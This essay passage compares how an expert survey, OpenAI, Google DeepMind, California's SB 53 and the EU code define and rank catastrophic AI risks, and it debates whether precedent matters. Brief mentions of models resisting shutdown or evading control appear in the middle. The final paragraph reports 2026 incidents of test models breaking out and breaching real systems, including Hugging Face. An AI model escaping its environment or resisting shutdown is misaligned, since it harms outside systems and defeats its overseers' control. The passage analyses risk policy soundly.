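Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. Precautions lowered the expected severity of every risk. Even so, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. Four of the averages show how much difference the experts thought precautions would make:

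| Risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the precautions short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The right-hand column is therefore less certain than the left.

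The results also show the value of collecting a whole distribution. The experts gave dangerous capabilities and false information almost the same average severity rating, 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5, but they put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 12.8 per cent for false information. Averaging the levels hides most of that difference because it treats them as evenly spaced, although the death toll can rise ten-thousandfold within the Severe level alone.

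### Who the experts were

Saeri and colleagues required participants to have at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of those completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. People who are worried about AI are probably more likely to volunteer. The experts also chose which risks they knew enough to rate, and people may specialise in a risk because it alarms them. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, so the result for one of the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent depends on a small group.

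None of this shows that the estimates are too high, and people who have studied a risk for years may have good reasons to be alarmed. But the researchers note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. They say their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but that means a risk they put at 10 per cent could still be 1 per cent. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for a catastrophe of roughly 800 million deaths.

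The format of the question may have raised the low estimates too. When people divide points among listed options, they tend towards an even split, which here would put 20 points on Catastrophic. This might partly explain why no risk fell below 5 per cent, even though the risks included exposure to toxic content and unequal performance across groups.

### A catastrophe measured in money

The study's "Catastrophic" level also covers a wide range of outcomes, since a loss of $100 billion can qualify without a single death. Hurricane Harvey did about $125 billion of damage in 2017 and killed roughly 100 people, so it would count as Catastrophic by cost but fall near the bottom of Severe by death toll. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths implies a value of $100,000 per death, whereas US regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At their rate, a million deaths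 would equal at least $10 trillion.

Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot with six testers, partly because some AI risks already appeared to cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion now fits no level. It is also unclear whether experts added up losses over the five years. One expert wrote that practical measures would struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. Added up over five years, losses at that rate would reach $100 billion and count as catastrophic. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI.

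MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That is surely right for a million deaths but less obvious for a $100 billion loss, since at least three hurricanes have each cost the United States that much since 2005. The published averages do not separate the two, so a reader can't tell how much of the 10 per cent refers to mass death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, and that the thresholds may not match in severity. They suggest, for instance, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

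The top level also has no upper limit. It includes both a disaster that kills 1 million people and the extinction of all 8 billion, so it has the same problem as the Codex scale, but at a much higher severity.

It would also be a mistake to treat the study's 18 risks as independent when combining their probabilities, because the risks overlap. A single biological attack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If the study's 18 risks overlapped completely, the chance of any catastrophe would be no higher than that of the largest single risk, about 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn readers not to infer one.

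### What one unlikely outcome does to the estimate

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the top level. Suppose a hazard has five possible outcomes:

| Deaths | Probability | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 15% | 15 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 |

The expected number of deaths is about 51,000, and the last row accounts for 98 per cent of that total. The most likely outcome is that nobody dies, and there is a 70 per cent chance of no more than one death. If assessors drop the last row as not credible, the estimate falls to about 1,000. The hazard would be Catastrophic on the military scale in either case, so readers could not tell from the severity category that the assessors had removed nearly all the expected harm.

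This makes the 5 per cent the most important number in the table, and it may also be the least reliable. These are the results for other probabilities of the million-death outcome, with the probability of no deaths adjusted to keep the total at 100 per cent:

| Probability of 1,000,000 deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 2,000 |
| 1% | About 11,000 |
| 5% | About 51,000 |
| 20% | About 201,000 |

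An average of 5 per cent can also hide serious disagreement. If nine experts say 1 per cent and a tenth says 41 per cent, the average is 5 per cent, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the extremes, and sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They published a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities. This interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether such experts are right.

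Waiting for evidence would not help much, because a decade without a catastrophe is likely whether the chance of one is 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent in every five years. The probability of such a decade is about 90 per cent in the first case and 99.8 per cent in the second.

Assessors may not need to know the exact probability, however. Even at 0.1 per cent, the million-death outcome adds 1,000 expected deaths, about as many as all the milder outcomes together. Anyone who wants to leave it out of the estimate therefore needs good reason to think its probability is well below 1 in 1,000, and doubts about the 5 per cent figure are not enough to show that.

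## Which extreme outcomes AI companies and laws take into account

Saeri and colleagues let their experts put points on any level of harm, but a company preparing to release a model has to decide in advance which disasters it will test for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published policies on this for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies and lawmakers word their tests of whether a harm is credible differently. OpenAI writes about "plausible" harms, Google DeepMind writes about "foreseeable" ones, and lawmakers in California and the European Union use other terms.

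### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In the 2023 version, OpenAI meant to test for "any possible worst-case scenarios", which is close to the "worst potential consequences" of the 1977 military standard. Since April 2025 it has tracked a risk only if the risk meets five criteria:

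1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm above the company's threshold.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

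Three kinds of capability currently qualify: those that help people make biological or chemical weapons, those that help with cyberattacks, and those that speed up AI research.

The "plausible" test is easy to pass because it requires a pathway but no precedent and no minimum probability. OpenAI accepts that it may need safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". A pathway is an account of how something could happen, and someone could write one for nearly any disaster. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The other criteria therefore account for most exclusions, and some of them have little to do with credibility. A disaster may be both likely and enormous and still be excluded because nobody has devised a test for it, or because it would unfold slowly enough for people to respond.

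The measurability criterion is practical because a company can't set a threshold for a capability it can't measure. But a risk can be just as large when the tests for it are poor. OpenAI partly allows for this with a second list of "research categories", which it studies and may later move to its main list. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to undermine safeguards, and to help someone build a nuclear weapon.

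The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in 2025. The category's top level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which would be a serious danger. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revised framework, with some welcoming its clearer risk categories.

OpenAI's highest capability level, Critical, is for a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", so a lack of past incidents is no argument against the rating. The company first had to apply it in 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was developing. It tightened security and paused some of the work without waiting for proof, so the burden of proof fell on whoever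 wanted to rule the catastrophe out, as in airliner certification. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity but still released it in November, with stronger safeguards, according to the assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Even when a company counts an outcome as credible, it still decides how much of the risk to accept. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), but the November assessment used the same three categories.

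### Google DeepMind's foreseeable paths

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind looks for risks using its own expertise and outside research, then analyses the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm. For each path it works out the minimum set of capabilities a model would need, and calls this a critical capability level. For example, blacking out a city might require a model to find an unknown software flaw, break into the power company's network and operate the controls. A model that could do only the first two would not have reached the level, though it might set off an alert. In April 2026 the company added lower, "tracked" levels in some areas for harms that are significant but less than severe.

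Google DeepMind also decides which outcomes count by arguing how each could happen and testing the model. Yet its list differs from OpenAI's. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI dropped, and nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI only studies. The two companies have similar technology and plenty of experts, so the difference suggests that the choice of outcomes depends a good deal on judgment. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the latest version improved the framework but left it reliant on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

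Outcomes outside the main paths get much less attention. Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the capability levels, because it should then lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to a severe scenario. This reasoning holds only if the company has found all the important paths. US nuclear regulators relied on a similar assumption when they left Class 9 accidents out of environmental reviews. Google DeepMind has committed to keep looking for new areas of risk.

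The company considers precedent later, when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It may look at how often related events have happened and how bad they were. It may also consider whether other public models offer the same capability with few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. That is reasonable for one company, but if all of them reason this way, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

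*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that analysts typically begin with the most severe potential outcomes and can find them by studying past cyberattacks such as NotPetya. NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, did roughly $10 billion of damage, by the US government's estimate. Even that is far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions, so OpenAI's cybersecurity category has to be based on an attack much worse than NotPetya.

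### "Foreseeable and material" in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things in the incident:

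- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The legislature left "foreseeable" and "material" undefined, much as the Department of Defense left "credible" undefined in 1993. In negligence cases, a harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated that general kind of harm, even if it had never happened before. "Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but it is unclear whether a very small chance of a million deaths is trivial. A developer could reasonably call that risk trivial because the chance is small, or material because of the expected number of deaths.

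The harm must come from a single incident, so the definition excludes harm that accumulates over many incidents. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents, those deaths would not meet the definition. A cyberattack carried out with a model might also fall outside it if a criminal directed each step, because the attack would have human oversight. The Act also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity by the federal government.

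The Act requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It does not forbid anyone to release a model that poses such a risk. The company that wants to release the model therefore initially decides which risks are foreseeable. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

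### The European code

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition has no minimum number of deaths. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign the code.

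Developers that sign the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer can't leave any of these out as not credible, but it can give one a low probability and choose which scenarios to study. It also lists other risks its model might pose and assesses those it judges to be systemic, considering such things as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

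The code seems to have changed what OpenAI assesses. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list of risks in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, has a section on harmful manipulation.

The companies and laws cover these outcomes:

| Outcome | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Google DeepMind | SB 53 | EU code |
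|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear or radiological weapons | Research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Partly, through AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Where there are numerical thresholds, they differ enormously. The last column divides the money threshold by the number of casualties, to show how each scale trades one against the other:

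| Scale | Casualties | Money | Dollars per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 882E, Catastrophic | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | About $20 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion | About $100,000 |

Each of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes would rate as Catastrophic on the military scale and would exceed California's casualty threshold, but even their combined 346 deaths would not meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm".

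### Whether extreme scenarios weaken ordinary safety rules

Some critics consider such gaps dangerous. Heidy Khlaaf, who was first author on the Codex hazard analysis, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute make this case in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Engineers in nuclear power and defence inherited risk thresholds that society had come to accept over decades. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have instead proposed their own thresholds, shaped by a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks. They call this "safety revisionism" because it replaces established methods and terms with vaguer ones. They fear that armed forces will adopt AI models that could never meet the standards for other safety-critical equipment.

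A model that misidentifies one target in 50 would fail any ordinary test for a weapon. Officials may find the same error rate tolerable if they compare it with human extinction, or with defeat by a rival that has better AI. An official who reads that a model poses no "severe" risk may also not realise that the term applies only to harms with thousands of casualties or more.

Companies can reply that their frameworks add to ordinary safety rules. OpenAI says it also works on many harms below its threshold, and Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to its other practices. Neither document exempts an aircraft or a weapon from the standards that already apply to it. This is a good answer as long as somebody applies those standards to AI. It is also hard to show that talk of extinction weakens those standards. Armies want new weapons and companies want contracts, so both might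 press for looser rules even if nobody had ever mentioned existential risk.

For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found a great deal of work on practical problems in existing systems, such as making models harder to fool and easier to interpret. They worry that equating AI safety with existential risk will drive away researchers with other concerns, mislead the public about the field, and lead people who doubt predictions of existential catastrophe to resist safety measures. They want the field to include extreme risks without being defined by them.

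A count of papers shows what researchers work on, though, not which dangers are greatest. A review of mainly peer-reviewed work may also undercount research on extreme risks, much of which appears on company websites and online forums. The three worries are about the effects of emphasising existential risk, so they are reasons to be careful about how prominently to discuss an outcome. An assessor could accept all three and still judge that outcome credible.

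### What precedent can and cannot settle

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, argues against waiting for harms to be observed, as a stricter test that counted only outcomes with some precedent would require. For example, it says people could predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. The governor commissioned the report after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, and it informed SB 53.

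The example is strong, but physicists could predict the explosion because they had a well-tested theory of fission. Forecasters can estimate a probability from the frequency of similar past events or from a theory of how the event comes about. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have neither for extinction caused by AI, so their figures are guesses. If they are right, confident low estimates are as unfounded as confident high ones. That supports their preference for policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, but it doesn't justify leaving extinction out of the outcomes considered.

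In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for disasters that end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". Regulators rewrote their rules after Three Mile Island and again after Fukushima, but nobody would be left to do so if they wrongly dismissed an extinction risk. Regulators who take such a risk too seriously can relax the precautions later.

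But Bostrom's argument applies equally to every extinction story, and an assessor who accepted them all would again be rating hazards by their worst conceivable outcome, which, as Leveson observed of worst-case analysis, makes every hazard severe. Precautions can also do lasting harm, for instance if they delay a medicine or put a dangerous technology under one government's control. The argument is a reason to demand stronger evidence before dismissing an irreversible outcome, but assessors still need some evidence to decide which of these outcomes are credible.

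Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why a confident dismissal deserves suspicion. Suppose an argument *A* gives a disaster *X* a tiny probability. The argument may itself be flawed, so the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A* sound) × P(*A* sound) + P(*X* | *A* flawed) × P(*A* flawed).

Suppose a panel argues that a disaster has a 1 in a billion chance of happening. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 if it is, then the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the panel's figure. A more precise calculation by the panel would hardly change the total, but checking the argument's assumptions might. The weakness of this method is that someone has to estimate the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. That chance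 is still close to zero for a kettle destroying a city, but for loss of control over AI, it is more or less what people already disagreed about.

The agent incidents of 2026 make some precursors of loss of control credible, such as a model escaping its test environment and attacking outside systems, but they do not establish that a model could keep control from people trying to take it back. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and that Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI had not been monitoring its model, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed to the company underestimating what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging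 Face breach* (2026).
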